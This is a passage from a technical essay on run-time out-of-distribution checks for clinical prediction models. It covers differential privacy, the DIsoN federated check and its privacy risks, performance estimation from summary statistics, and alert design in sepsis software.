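Here ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. When δ is 0, the inequality also limits how confident an attacker can become that a patient's record was used. If the attacker starts with a 50% belief, the summary can raise it to at most 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.995% when ε is 10.

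Once the developer has released a private summary, hospitals can use it as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee. Releasing more statistics about the same patients does weaken it, and under the simplest rule the total ε is the sum of the values for each release.

The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest change that one person could cause. One common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is that change divided by ε. For example, the ages of the 193 patients in the multiple sclerosis training set could be limited to a range from 20 to 90, with ε set to 1.

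- **Mean age.** Replacing one patient can change the sum of the ages by at most 70 years, so it changes the mean by at most 70/193, or 0.36 years. With noise of that scale, the published mean is within about 1.1 years of the truth 95% of the time.
- **Highest age.** If everyone is 20 and one patient is replaced by a 90-year-old, the maximum jumps by 70 years. The noise needs a scale of 70 years, and half the time the published maximum will be wrong by more than 49 years.

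The maximum gets this much noise even if the real data contain many people near 90, because the simple method sets the noise for the worst case. The method therefore keeps averages usable, but not exact boundaries. A developer can publish a private percentile with much less noise, using a procedure that favours ages with about the right number of patients on each side. Its accuracy depends on having enough patients near the cut-off, and the cut-off has to be some distance from the edge of the data.

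Averages also become unreliable when too many are released from a small dataset. A mean-and-covariance summary of eight variables contains 44 numbers. If they share an ε of 1 equally under the simple rule, each gets 1/44, and the noise in the mean age of 193 patients grows from 0.36 to 16 years. With 50,000 patients, the same split would give noise of 0.06 years. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but a developer with 193 patients still has to add much more than one with 50,000.

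### How much protection is enough in practice?

A weak privacy guarantee can still prevent much of what known attacks achieve. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained private versions of the cancer model and attacked them in the same way as the others. The table shows the result of the best of their three attacks on each logistic regression, averaged over all six cohorts. Guessing scores 0.50. The AUROC is somewhat inflated because the models were tested on the 964-patient cohort, which was also part of their training data.

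| Training | Best attack score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| ε = 100 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| ε = 10 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| ε = 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

At an ε of 10, the model performs almost as well as before, and the attack is noticeably weaker but still succeeds much more often than guessing would. At an ε of 1, both the attack and the model mostly fail.

The researchers also propose a defence that rebuilds the model from simplified versions of its outputs and scrambles the parameters. It hides the parameters well but offers no guarantee about what the outputs reveal. For logistic regression, its most protective version had an AUROC of 0.68, and the best attack scored 0.82 against it. Ordinary differential privacy with an ε of 10 did better on both measures. For the neural network, the new defence did slightly better.

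### Private density models

Waites and Cummings applied differential privacy to a normalizing flow by changing how the software adjusts the network's weights during training:

1. The software draws a small random batch of training records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, which is the change in the weights that would make that record more probable.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the software shortens it to the limit.
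4. It averages the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights.
5. It keeps track of the privacy spent so far and stops when this reaches the chosen ε.

The third step limits how much any one person's data can change the weights, so a known amount of noise can hide anyone's contribution. This method, called DP-SGD, also works for prediction models.

On a standard dataset of 26,733 records with ten variables, the private flow did much better than a private Gaussian mixture. With ε at 0.5, it gave held-out records a density several hundred times higher on average. That roughly matched the mixture's best result at an ε of about 4. These figures leave out the privacy loss from choosing the training settings, which a developer working with real patients would have to include.

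Waites and Cummings then used the flow to flag any record whose density fell below a threshold. The private flow detected anomalies about as well as a Gaussian mixture without privacy protection, and less well than an unprotected flow. This is encouraging, but the anomalies were artificial. Each of their values lay between the 5th and 30th percentiles or between the 70th and 95th, so no single value was extreme and the anomalies could be detected only by their unusual combinations of values. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to real but rare patients. Waites and Cummings also assumed a public test set for choosing the threshold, which a hospital may not have.

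In a second suggested design, the developer keeps the density models. The developer divides the training records into, say, ten parts and trains an ordinary flow on each. For a new patient, each flow votes on whether the patient looks familiar, and the software chooses the final answer at random with odds that depend on the votes. With ε at 1, eight out of ten votes for "familiar" give a 95% chance of that answer, and six give 73%.

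The flows can be accurate because they are trained without added noise. But every answer weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simple rule, a ward with 200 admissions a month would reach a total ε of 2,400 in a year at that setting. A doctor who asked twice about the same patient might also get two different answers.

### What happens to rare patients

Private training can make a model much worse on uncommon cases. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) used DP-SGD to train clinical models on MIMIC-III and on 112,120 chest X-rays. The table compares AUROCs without privacy and at their strictest privacy setting. The first three models are logistic regressions, and the fourth is a neural network.

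| Task | No privacy | Strict privacy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Start of drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Fourteen findings on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

Losses were largest where the outcome was rare, as with deaths and most X-ray findings. On handwritten digits, where every class is common, accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 93.8%. The X-ray model did worst despite having the most data, so a large dataset alone doesn't solve the problem.

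The researchers also measured influence, or how much each group of training patients improved or worsened the predictions for test patients. The patients who died were the most helpful group for predicting death in models trained without privacy, but the survivors were the most helpful in private models. For Black test patients, adding privacy changed the most helpful group from Black to white training patients. Standard fairness measures showed little of this, probably because the private models predicted poorly for everyone.

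The privacy guarantee can't be the only cause of these losses. The X-ray model's AUROC still fell to 0.51 when the researchers added so little noise that ε was about 174,000, which guarantees no privacy. Something in the training method, such as the limit on each patient's gradient, must have caused most of the drop, so a better method might lose less at the same ε.

Those were prediction models, but the limit on gradients should affect a density model similarly, and the consequences for a density check could be worse. A patient to whom the model assigns a low probability tends to have a long gradient. Suppose the limit is 1, a typical patient's gradient has a length of 0.5, and a 20-year-old's has a length of 20. The limit leaves the typical patient's influence unchanged but cuts the 20-year-old's to a twentieth. The finished model will then underestimate how common young patients were.

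A prediction model can still serve most patients well despite this. A density check is most useful at the edge of the training data, where it has to separate rare patients from unprecedented ones. If private training makes rare patients look unprecedented, the check will withhold predictions that the training data would have supported. Minority patients are likely to lose the most, as city residents did in the RelAI experiment even without privacy protection. The noise can also cause the opposite error by giving some density to regions where there were no training patients.

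Part of this loss is unavoidable, because differential privacy has to hide whether the training data included one 20-year-old or none. But a single patient adds little to a density check, and the protection weakens quickly as a group grows. If the developer's 50,000 patients include 400 people under 30, a private count with an ε of 1 will be within three of the true number 95% of the time. The deploying hospital can then easily tell 400 from none. It can't tell two from none, but two patients would be too few to justify trusting a prediction anyway.

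A developer can't publish a count for every kind of patient. Dividing eight variables into five bands each gives 390,625 combinations, far more than there are patients, and most of the counts would be too small to distinguish from the noise. But the developer can choose a few groups in advance, such as age bands, places of residence and important diagnoses, and publish private counts for them with the density model. This works even for a small dataset, because the noise in a count doesn't grow as the number of patients shrinks. If the density model flags a patient from a group with a large count, the doctor has reason to suspect that the flag comes from the private training rather than the patient.

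## Can the check be run where the records are held?

A developer can avoid compressing the training records by keeping them and letting hospitals query them over a network. In the simplest version, the hospital sends the new patient's values over an encrypted connection, and the developer's software searches the records and returns a density score and a local accuracy. For the invented lactate model, the hospital would learn whether the training data included 400 people like the 20-year-old or none, and that the model was right about only 60% of the patients most like the 70-year-old.

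Running the check where the records are held gives the same scores as if the hospital had the records, but the new patient's data must leave the hospital. This hardly matters if the prediction model runs on the developer's servers, because the data are already there. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers would be disclosing data it otherwise keeps, and would need a contract and a legal basis for doing so.

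The Paragon Health Institute, an American policy group, has proposed a similar voluntary tool for medical images. It would compare each patient's image with the device's training and test data before a doctor uses the device. If the image is an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, look for other evidence, or give its output less weight. The institute presents this as an alternative to forcing companies to disclose their training data.

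### How DIsoN separates a scan from the training data

Wagner and colleagues (2025) designed *DIsoN*, a check in which neither the training images nor the new scan moves. They argue that a detector works better if it can compare a new scan directly with the training data, and that existing methods either discard those data after deployment or assume that both are in one place. According to Papernotes' *DIsoN*, a summary of the research, substitutes such as summary statistics, prototypes and synthetic samples don't capture every characteristic of the original data.

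DIsoN, short for Decentralized Isolation Networks, trains a small classifier for each new scan to tell it apart from the training scans. If the scan contains something the training scans lack, it is easy to separate and training finishes quickly. Training takes longer if the scan looks like many of them. The training method is borrowed from federated learning, in which several sites train one model by exchanging its parameters instead of their data.

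1. The developer copies the part of the diagnostic network that extracts features from an image and adds a new output layer with two answers, "training scan" and "new scan". It sends this network to the hospital.
2. The developer trains its copy on training scans, all labelled "training scan". The hospital trains its copy on the patient's scan alone, labelled "new scan".
3. The hospital sends its parameters back, and the developer averages the two sets.
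4. Both sites test the averaged network on their own data. If it recognises the new scan and most of the training scans, the check ends. Otherwise the two sites start another round from the averaged parameters.
5. The score is the number of rounds. A low number means the scan is unfamiliar.

The averaging formula is

θ_new = α θ_S + (1 − α) θ_T

where θ_S are the developer's parameters, θ_T are the hospital's, and α is the weight given to the developer's side. Wagner and colleagues set α to 0.8. According to Papernotes, the network has to classify the new scan correctly five times in a row and get at least 85% of the training scans right before the check ends.

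Neither site alone could train a network to tell new scans from training scans. A copy trained on only one scan, always labelled "new scan", can learn to give that label to everything, and the developer's copy can learn to label everything "training scan". The averaged network improves only where the two sites' data differ.

For example, if a parameter that responds to some pattern in the image starts at 2.0, the hospital's training might raise it to 4.0. If the training scans contain the same pattern, the developer's training might lower the parameter to 1.5. The average is then 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 2.0, so the parameter ends the round where it started. If the pattern is a ruler that no training scan contains, the developer's training leaves the parameter at 2.0, and the average is 2.4. After a few such rounds, the network recognises the scan by its ruler.

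### When the exchange matches training in one place

Wagner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this exchange gives exactly the same network as putting all the data on one computer. Suppose that computer trains on batches of B training scans plus N copies of the new scan. If g_S is the average gradient for the training scans and g_T is the gradient for the new one, the gradient for the whole batch is

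g = (B g_S + N g_T) / (B + N)

In the decentralised version, each site takes one step of size η from the same starting point θ. The average is then

α(θ − η g_S) + (1 − α)(θ − η g_T) = θ − η[α g_S + (1 − α) g_T]

The two results are equal if α = B / (B + N). With batches of 16 training scans, an α of 0.8 has the same effect as adding four copies of the new scan to each batch.

The proof covers one plain gradient step per round. In the experiments, each site took enough steps per round for roughly one pass through the training data, or about 80 steps for the skin images. Taking more steps per round reduces communication but only approximates training in one place, so the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

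Without random rotations, crops or colour changes, the network quickly memorised the new scan whether or not it was unusual. Adding them raised the AUROC on skin images by almost 14 percentage points. A second version, CC-DIsoN, compares the new scan only with training scans that have the diagnosis the model predicted. This raised the AUROC by just one percentage point on average, but it considerably reduced false alarms.

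### Twelve tests on medical images

The researchers tested DIsoN on four kinds of image. In the first three tests, the unfamiliar images contained a visible object that the training images lacked: a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, a ruler beside a skin lesion, or text on a breast ultrasound. The other nine tests used small patches of microscope slides. In seven of these, the unfamiliar patches showed different cancers, some of them from dogs. In the other two, the unfamiliar patches came from different medical applications and had different stains.

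The table gives the AUROC from the preprint for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. ViM combines the model's logits with its internal features. CIDER and PALM change how the developer trains the diagnostic network so that images of each class lie close together, and then apply a Mahalanobis distance.

| Check | Pacemaker | Ruler | Text | Other cancers, average | Other stains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
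| Highest probability | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| CIDER | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| PALM | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| CC-DIsoN | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

CC-DIsoN had the highest AUROC in seven of the 12 tests. It averaged 0.79 on the first three, compared with 0.74 for CIDER, the next best. Papernotes gives revised figures for the conference version, and these increase the lead over CIDER from about five points to ten.

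A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 still makes many errors. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images in the first three tests, CC-DIsoN would also have to flag 56% of the familiar ones, and CIDER would have to flag 72%. A hospital is more likely to choose a threshold that flags 10% of familiar images. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in the intensive-care comparison, CC-DIsoN would then catch about 45% of the unfamiliar images, CIDER 36% and the plain Mahalanobis distance 21%.

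Wagner and colleagues conclude that comparing scans directly with the training data improves detection. Their results are consistent with this, but the preprint does not compare DIsoN with an ordinary nearest-neighbour search of the training images, which would also use them directly. DIsoN also differs from the summaries in that it retrains the feature extractor for every scan. A network trained to recognise skin cancer may have learned to ignore rulers, and a distance computed from its features would then miss them even if the records were available. Retraining can make the ruler detectable again. On intensive-care tables, where the features were ordinary measurements, summaries did about as well as the records.

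The tests also measured only whether an image was unfamiliar. A model may diagnose a lesion correctly despite the ruler beside it, and a radiologist can see a pacemaker without help. DIsoN is a density check, so it wouldn't flag a familiar kind of scan on which the diagnostic model often fails. The developer could run a local-fit check on the same records, but would need the scan or its features to find the right neighbours.

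### What each scan costs

DIsoN takes between 40 seconds and four minutes per scan, depending on the dataset. Ordinary scans, which are the great majority, take longest because they need the most rounds. Giving the training data more weight improves detection but adds rounds, while a network that needs about twice as much computation brought no consistent gain. A hospital could save time by stopping as soon as a scan passes the threshold. For example, if scans that need fewer than 30 rounds count as unfamiliar, the check can stop at 30 even if an ordinary scan would take 60 or 200.

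Sending the parameters could take longer than the training. The ResNet18 used in the study has about 11 million parameters, or 45 megabytes at four bytes each. A check with 50 rounds would send about 4.5 gigabytes in total, which takes six minutes at 100 megabits per second. That delay is acceptable for patients whose X-rays will wait hours for a report, but too long for someone with a suspected stroke.

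The developer needs more computing as more hospitals use the model. If 300 hospitals each check 100 scans a day, and each scan takes a minute of computing, the developer needs 500 hours of computing a day, or 21 graphics cards running continuously. It also has to keep the training records, with a legal basis for doing so, for as long as any hospital uses the model. If its permit expires or the company closes, the check stops at every hospital at once, whereas a hospital that has a reference summary can keep using that summary.

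Wagner and colleagues suggest that developers could sell remote checking as a service alongside their models, which would give them a reason to pay for the computing. The hospital would also depend on the company whose model it is checking, so the contract should specify how long the service will last.

### What parameters trained on one patient reveal

The hospital keeps the scan but sends the developer parameters trained on that scan alone. The developer knows the earlier parameters, so it can see exactly how the scan changed them. For a simple model, that difference is enough to recover the patient's data.

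Suppose a hospital used the same method with a logistic regression on age and lactate, and the new patient is the 70-year-old with a lactate of 4.1. In one training step, each weight changes by the change in the constant times the patient's value for that variable. If the constant rises by 0.005, the weight for age rises by 0.35 and the weight for lactate by 0.0205. The developer divides both weight changes by 0.005 and gets the patient's age and lactate, 70 and 4.1. Taking more steps wouldn't protect the patient, because every plain gradient step changes the numbers in the same proportions.

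An image network is harder to reverse. After one plain step, the same division applied to the output layer would give the scan's internal features but not its pixels. DIsoN takes many steps on randomly altered copies of the scan, so an attacker would have to search for an image that would change the parameters in the same way. This search is called gradient inversion, and *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy To Enhance* (2024) describes it as surprisingly successful in early studies.

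Gradient inversion generally works best when few records contribute to an update, and in DIsoN the hospital's update comes from a single scan. The attacker also sees a new update from that scan in every round. Many local steps and random alterations make the attack harder, but a dishonest developer could try to overcome them by choosing starting parameters that expose more of the image. How much of a scan someone could recover from DIsoN is therefore an open question, and the preprint's experiments do not test it. The experiments support the preprint's claim to respect privacy only in the sense that the raw images stay where they are. CC-DIsoN also sends the developer the predicted diagnosis, which discloses something about the patient without any attack.

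Information flows the other way too. The hospital receives the averaged parameters and knows its own, so it can calculate the developer's:

θ_S = (θ_new − 0.2 θ_T) / 0.8

The check's results come from training on the developer's records. In the attack on the LORIS cancer model, averaging over many training runs made it easier to detect which patients' records the developers had used. A hospital that checks thousands of scans collects results from thousands of runs. It could also submit a particular person's scan and see whether that scan takes unusually many rounds to separate, which might indicate that it was in the training data.

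The usual defences work poorly here. Differential privacy hides one person among many, but the hospital's side of the exchange has only one person. Adding enough noise to make the parameters look much the same for any scan would also hide whether the scan is unfamiliar. Secure aggregation reveals only the combined parameters of several sites, but with two sites, each can subtract its own contribution to recover the other's. A trusted third party could receive both sets of parameters and return only the score, but it would have to run every round itself, because the averaged parameters reveal each side's contribution to the other. In that case, the hospital might as well send it the scan.

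A hospital considering DIsoN should treat the parameters as patient data until someone has tested whether scans can be reconstructed from them. Its contract should forbid the developer from keeping the parameters or trying to reconstruct scans. Sending the scan itself under a similar contract is then a serious alternative, because it is faster and allows a local-fit check.

### Sending the hospital's statistics to the developer

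A developer can estimate how well a model will do overall at a hospital without the hospital sending any individual patient's data. The hospital sends averages for its patients, and the developer makes the estimate by giving more weight to the training patients who resemble them. El-Hay and Yanover (2022) worked out this method in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*.

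Suppose 800 of a developer's 1,000 test patients are under 70. The model is correct for 90% of them and 70% of the other 200, so its overall accuracy is 86%. A hospital reports that half its patients are 70 or older. The developer gives each older test patient four times the weight of a younger one, so that both groups count equally, and the estimated accuracy at the hospital falls to 80%.

With dozens of statistics, many different sets of weights would reproduce the hospital's figures. El-Hay and Yanover choose the most even set. They maximise the entropy of the weights,

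H(w) = −Σ w_i log w_i

while requiring that the weights are not negative, add up to 1, and give the hospital's averages. The solution gives patient i a weight proportional to exp(z_i · ν), where z_i lists the patient's values for the reported statistics and ν contains one fitted number per statistic. The developer then calculates the AUROC or the Brier score on the weighted patients.

The method works only if the statistics capture most of the difference between the two populations and the developer has some patients of every kind that the hospital treats. If the developer has no 20-year-olds, for example, no weighting can make its 50-year-olds stand in for the hospital's 20-year-olds. The software can detect some cases where a kind of patient is missing, because it then can't reproduce the hospital's averages, but not all of them.

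El-Hay and Yanover tested the first condition in simulations with 5,000 patients and ten variables. The model's AUROC fell by more than 0.11 at the new site. The developer received the mean and variance of every variable for patients with and without the outcome, but no correlations. The average error of the estimated AUROC was 0.011 when the correlations differed little between the sites and 0.043 when they differed strongly.

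They then used records of 7,510 people in England with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, to predict surgery or death within three years. In one test, the model and the weights came from patients over 34, and the new population was everyone else. The estimates were close to the true performance, but they had removed age from the variables because otherwise the two groups would not have overlapped.

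### How accurate are the estimates?

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, then used five American databases of people taking medication for major depression, ranging from 205,789 to 3.3 million people. For each database, they trained models to predict five events within a year, such as a fracture or a seizure, and estimated how well the models would do on the other four databases. Some models used only age and sex, while others also used 84 facts about medical history.

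For most of the larger models, the estimated AUROC was closer to the true value than the AUROC from the developer's own test patients. Estimates for the age-and-sex models were less accurate, and some were further from the true value than the developer's unadjusted figure. In some of those cases, the software had given no estimate for the larger model because the populations seemed not to overlap, but it couldn't detect this problem from age and sex alone. The share of people aged 65 or over was 0.7% in one database and 97.2% in another, so estimates between some pairs of databases were bound to fail.

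El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025), in *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, again used each of five American sources in turn as the developer's data. The table shows the error that 95% of the estimates did not exceed.

| Measure | What it shows | Error at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the model ranks patients | 0.03 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | Whether the average predicted risk matches the actual rate | 0.08 |
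| Brier score | Average squared error of the predicted risks | 0.0002 |
| Scaled Brier score | The same, compared with giving everyone the average risk | 0.07 |

The figure for the Brier score looks far better than the others, possibly only because the outcomes are rare. In one of the 2023 databases, 0.4% of people had a fracture, and a model that gave everyone that risk would have a Brier score of 0.004. The scaled Brier score is more informative because it accounts for how common the outcome is.

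An AUROC estimate with an error of 0.03 is accurate enough to detect a serious decline. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, fell from the 0.76 or more that Epic reported to a pooled 0.65 across outside evaluations. Such an estimate is less useful for ordinary declines. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of 84 studies, found that models lost 0.037 on average at new hospitals, although about half lost more than 0.05. The 0.03 figure is the 95th percentile of errors in the benchmark, so most estimates were more accurate. But the benchmark's databases were all American and very large, and a small hospital's averages would be less certain.

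The method is more useful to developers than to hospitals. The standard version needs averages for patients with and without the outcome, so the hospital must already know what happened to its past patients. If it also has the model, it can test the model on those patients directly, which requires neither of the method's assumptions. A developer can use published statistics to compare candidate models before any hospital installs one. El-Hay and colleagues recommend the method for this purpose, but say that a real external validation is probably unavoidable in the end.

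### Validation across several hospitals

Hospitals that know their patients' outcomes can also validate a model together without pooling their records. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model did this in the simplest way, by pooling only their results. An AUROC for all the patients together is harder to compute, because it depends on how the model ranks patients at one hospital against patients at another.

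A method called ROC-GLM gets round this by assuming a smooth shape for the curve behind the AUROC:

sensitivity = Φ(a + b Φ⁻¹(t))

Here t is the false-alarm rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The hospitals share the model's scores for patients without the outcome, adding noise to protect those patients. Each hospital then ranks its own patients with the outcome against these scores and sends only the sums needed to fit a and b. The AUROC is Φ(a / √(1 + b²)), so if a is 1.2 and b is 1, it is 0.80. The result will be less accurate if the true curve has a different shape or the hospitals add a lot of noise.

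Federated calibration applies the same idea to predicted risks. For each band of risk, every hospital sends a coordinator its number of patients, predicted deaths and actual deaths. The coordinator adds these up and corrects the model if the predicted and actual totals differ. The hospitals can also fit one shared temperature by exchanging gradients instead.

Pooling hospitals' results can hide errors at individual hospitals. Suppose the model predicts 50 deaths at one hospital, where 40 patients die, and 25 at another, where 35 die. Predicted and actual deaths both total 75, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is off by 10 at each hospital. Each hospital should therefore see its own figures as well as the total, though even these check the model only on a group of patients and not on any individual.

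## What must a record-free check do to be usable at run time?

A check that performs well in an experiment can still fail on a ward if it is too slow, needs a blood test that clinicians haven't ordered, or produces alerts that staff can't act on. Much of the practical evidence comes from COMPOSER, a sepsis model with a built-in density check that the University of California San Diego uses in two emergency departments.

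*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes sepsis prediction software in which an encoder turns each patient's data into 40 numbers every hour. The software compares these with two stored sets of encoded training examples, one with sepsis and one without. If the patient is less typical than 95% of the examples in both sets, the software gives no risk score and labels that hour "indeterminate".

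The stored examples are still patients' encoded records, but the method doesn't really need them. It measures typicality by adding up the cosine similarities between the new patient and every example in a set. If u is the new patient's list of numbers divided by its length, and u_j is the same for example j, then

Σ_j u · u_j = u · (Σ_j u_j)

A developer could therefore add up the examples in advance and ship one list of 40 totals and a cut-off for each set. With thousands of examples, the results would be practically the same.

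### An answer for one patient, in time

A run-time check has to assess each patient's prediction. SUDO and local validation give only an average for a group, so the doctor still doesn't know whether to trust the prediction for the patient in front of them. The answer also has to arrive before the doctor acts. Compact summaries are easily fast enough, since a covariance distance on 100 variables takes about 10,000 multiplications. A remote exchange that takes up to four minutes per scan, as DIsoN's does, would suit a queue of routine X-rays but would be too slow for 60 emergency patients who each need a new score every hour.

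Waiting for data usually takes longer than computing. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) chose hourly scoring so that enough data would be available for a prediction. Some results will still be missing, and the check has to work without them.

### Missing values and yes-or-no variables

Most of the experiments described so far avoided this problem. Nicora and colleagues, Azizmalayeri and colleagues, and Peracchio and colleagues all left out patients with missing data. But real records can be very incomplete. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), half of the 3,434 people studied in a Canadian Parkinson's disease network lacked at least 75.6% of the entries the models could have used.

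A check that requires complete records would give no answer for most such patients, and one that fills the gaps with averages would make an empty record look ordinary. With a mean-and-covariance summary, the software can instead use only the measured variables and the cut-off for that number of variables. This is valid but detects less. Patient B from the earlier example, with a standardised haemoglobin of 2 and a haematocrit of −2, has a D² of 80 against a cut-off of 9.2. If the laboratory reports only the haemoglobin, D² is 4 against a cut-off of 6.6, and the patient passes. The software should therefore show how many variables it used. Borders and prototypes can also skip missing variables, but an ordinary autoencoder needs a value for every variable.

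COMPOSER carries the last measurement forward and shrinks it towards the average as it ages. After t hours, it multiplies the standardised value by

2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²t/24)))

where α is a number learned for each variable. If α is 1, a day-old lactate that was 3 standard deviations above average counts as only 1.6. This is reasonable for prediction, but it also makes a poorly monitored patient look more typical. Shashikumar and colleagues compensate by selecting the stored examples partly by how much data they lacked, so that the check can refuse patients with too many gaps.

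Yes-or-no variables cause a different problem. Suppose 500 of a developer's 50,000 patients were on dialysis, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so a dialysis patient is almost 10 standard deviations above average. If dialysis is unrelated to the other variables, it adds about 99 to D². With 20 variables the cut-off is about 38, so the check flags every dialysis patient even though the training data included 500 dialysis patients. A developer can avoid this by leaving rare categories out of the distance and supplying a patient count for each one.

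### A threshold fixed before release

The developer has to set the threshold before release, because the hospital has no training records to tune it on. The example in RelAI's guide sets it at the 95th percentile of the validation patients' errors, which should flag about 5% of ordinary patients. The package can also plot the model's performance at different percentiles to help the developer choose.

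The real false-alarm rate may differ from the intended one even when the patients have not changed. With 300 validation patients, only six lie above the 98th percentile, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%. COMPOSER's cut-off was meant to flag 5%, but the check rejected 14% to 16% of the hours without sepsis in emergency departments and 25% to 28% in intensive care. These ranges include the hospital where the model was trained. The rates were probably higher than intended because the stored examples were a selected group with fewer gaps in their data than ordinary patients. Developers should therefore report both the intended share of patients flagged and the actual share at each test hospital.

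The hospital can run the check on its own past patients before using it. If the check flags 20% of them when the developer expected 2%, raising the threshold until it flags only 2% would remove the extra alerts without improving the model for those patients. The hospital should first look for a cause, such as a laboratory that reports lactate in different units, and then use the known outcomes to see whether the model does worse for the flagged patients.

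### How many alerts are right?

When OOD patients are rare, false alerts can outnumber true ones even if the check is good. Consider a hospital with 1,000 patients a week, 2% of them OOD. Suppose the check detects 78% of OOD patients, as RelAI did in simulation, and flags 2% of the others, the rate its threshold was meant to give. It will flag about 16 of the 20 OOD patients and about 20 of the 980 ordinary ones, so only 44% of the alerts are right. In general,

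share of alerts that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of OOD patients, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps d and f the same.

| OOD patients | True alerts per week | False alerts per week | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 18 | 81% |
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 20 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 4% |

At least 2.5% of patients must be out of distribution for half the alerts to be right. This estimate is optimistic, since RelAI flagged more than half of the ordinary patients in its multiple sclerosis test.

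A true alert means that the patient is unfamiliar, but the model's prediction may still be right. Suppose the model is wrong for 30% of unfamiliar patients and 12% of familiar ones. In the 2% example, it makes about 124 wrong predictions a week, and the density check flags about seven of them. Most of the errors involve familiar patients, so a hospital that wants to catch those errors also needs a local-fit check.

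Flagging only the most extreme cases can reduce false alerts. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes a score that uses only summary statistics from the training data to build a second risk model, then ranks patients by how much the two models disagree. For the 1% of patients with the greatest disagreement, the GRACE score, which predicts outcomes after a heart attack, did little better than random guessing. Flagging only that 1% would mean 10 alerts a week in the example.

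Staff may accept alerts that are usually wrong if they know what to do about them. In earlier tests in emergency departments, only about 20% of COMPOSER's positive predictions were right. But when Boussina and colleagues deployed the model, nurses closed only 5.9% of its sepsis alerts without responding, and they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half. The departments saw about 100,000 patients a year and received 235 alerts a month, or 2.8 per 100 patients, compared with 3.5 in the 2% example.

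The death rate among sepsis patients was also 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers' model predicted it would have been without the alerts. However, the study was not randomised, and it tested the whole alert system, so it provides no separate evidence that refusing unreliable predictions saved lives.

### A reason the clinician can act on

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. In the emergency departments, nurses get an alert only when the risk score is above a threshold, so a refused prediction apparently looks the same to them as a low score.

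If an alert came with a reason, staff could act on it. They can order tests if too many values are missing, or repeat the blood count if haemoglobin and haematocrit disagree. Borders can show which variable is out of range, a covariance summary can show which measurements don't fit together, and an autoencoder can list the variables it rebuilt worst. RelAI's proxy can show a rule if it is a decision tree, but there is no simple reason to show if it is a neural network. Peracchio and colleagues leave explanations of RelAI's alerts to future work.

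Adding detail to an alert doesn't always make it more helpful. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed eight physicians mock-ups of a pneumonia detector. One alert warned of unusual input when the X-ray appeared to show a child. All four non-radiologists wanted this alert, but only one of the four radiologists did. A longer version showed typical training images, which the physicians mostly found unhelpful. Omitting them also helps protect privacy, because a developer would have to ship patients' images to show them. In a second study with 33 radiologists, alerts about unusually high or low confidence did not improve accuracy. That study did not include the unusual-input alert.

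The software can also pass doubtful cases to another tool. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system in which a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses when COMPOSER's risk score is in an uncertain range. This helps with borderline scores, but a patient whom the density check rejects has no score to pass on.

Bi and colleagues avoid refusals by listing possible diagnoses. The developer uses a separate set of patients to find a cut-off for each diagnosis, and the list includes every diagnosis for which 1 minus the predicted probability is no higher than its cut-off. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.40 for Parkinson's disease, 0.97 for the rarer atypical group and 0.80 for healthy. If the predicted probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 respectively, the list contains Parkinson's disease and the atypical group. The developer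 has to ship only the three cut-offs with the model.

The most likely diagnosis was right for 89% of the Canadian records but only 10% of those in the atypical group. The lists contained the recorded diagnosis for 93% of records overall and 98% of the atypical group, and they averaged 1.85 of the three possible diagnoses. Combining the lists from 21 analyses that made different assumptions about missing data raised the overall figure to about 99%, but it also raised the average length to 2.29, so many lists ruled out little. The cut-offs are reliable only if new patients resemble those used to set them.

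### What clinicians do when a prediction is withheld

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn’t know." Withholding unreliable predictions would solve this. Developers often assume that when doctors get no prediction, they decide as they would have without the software.

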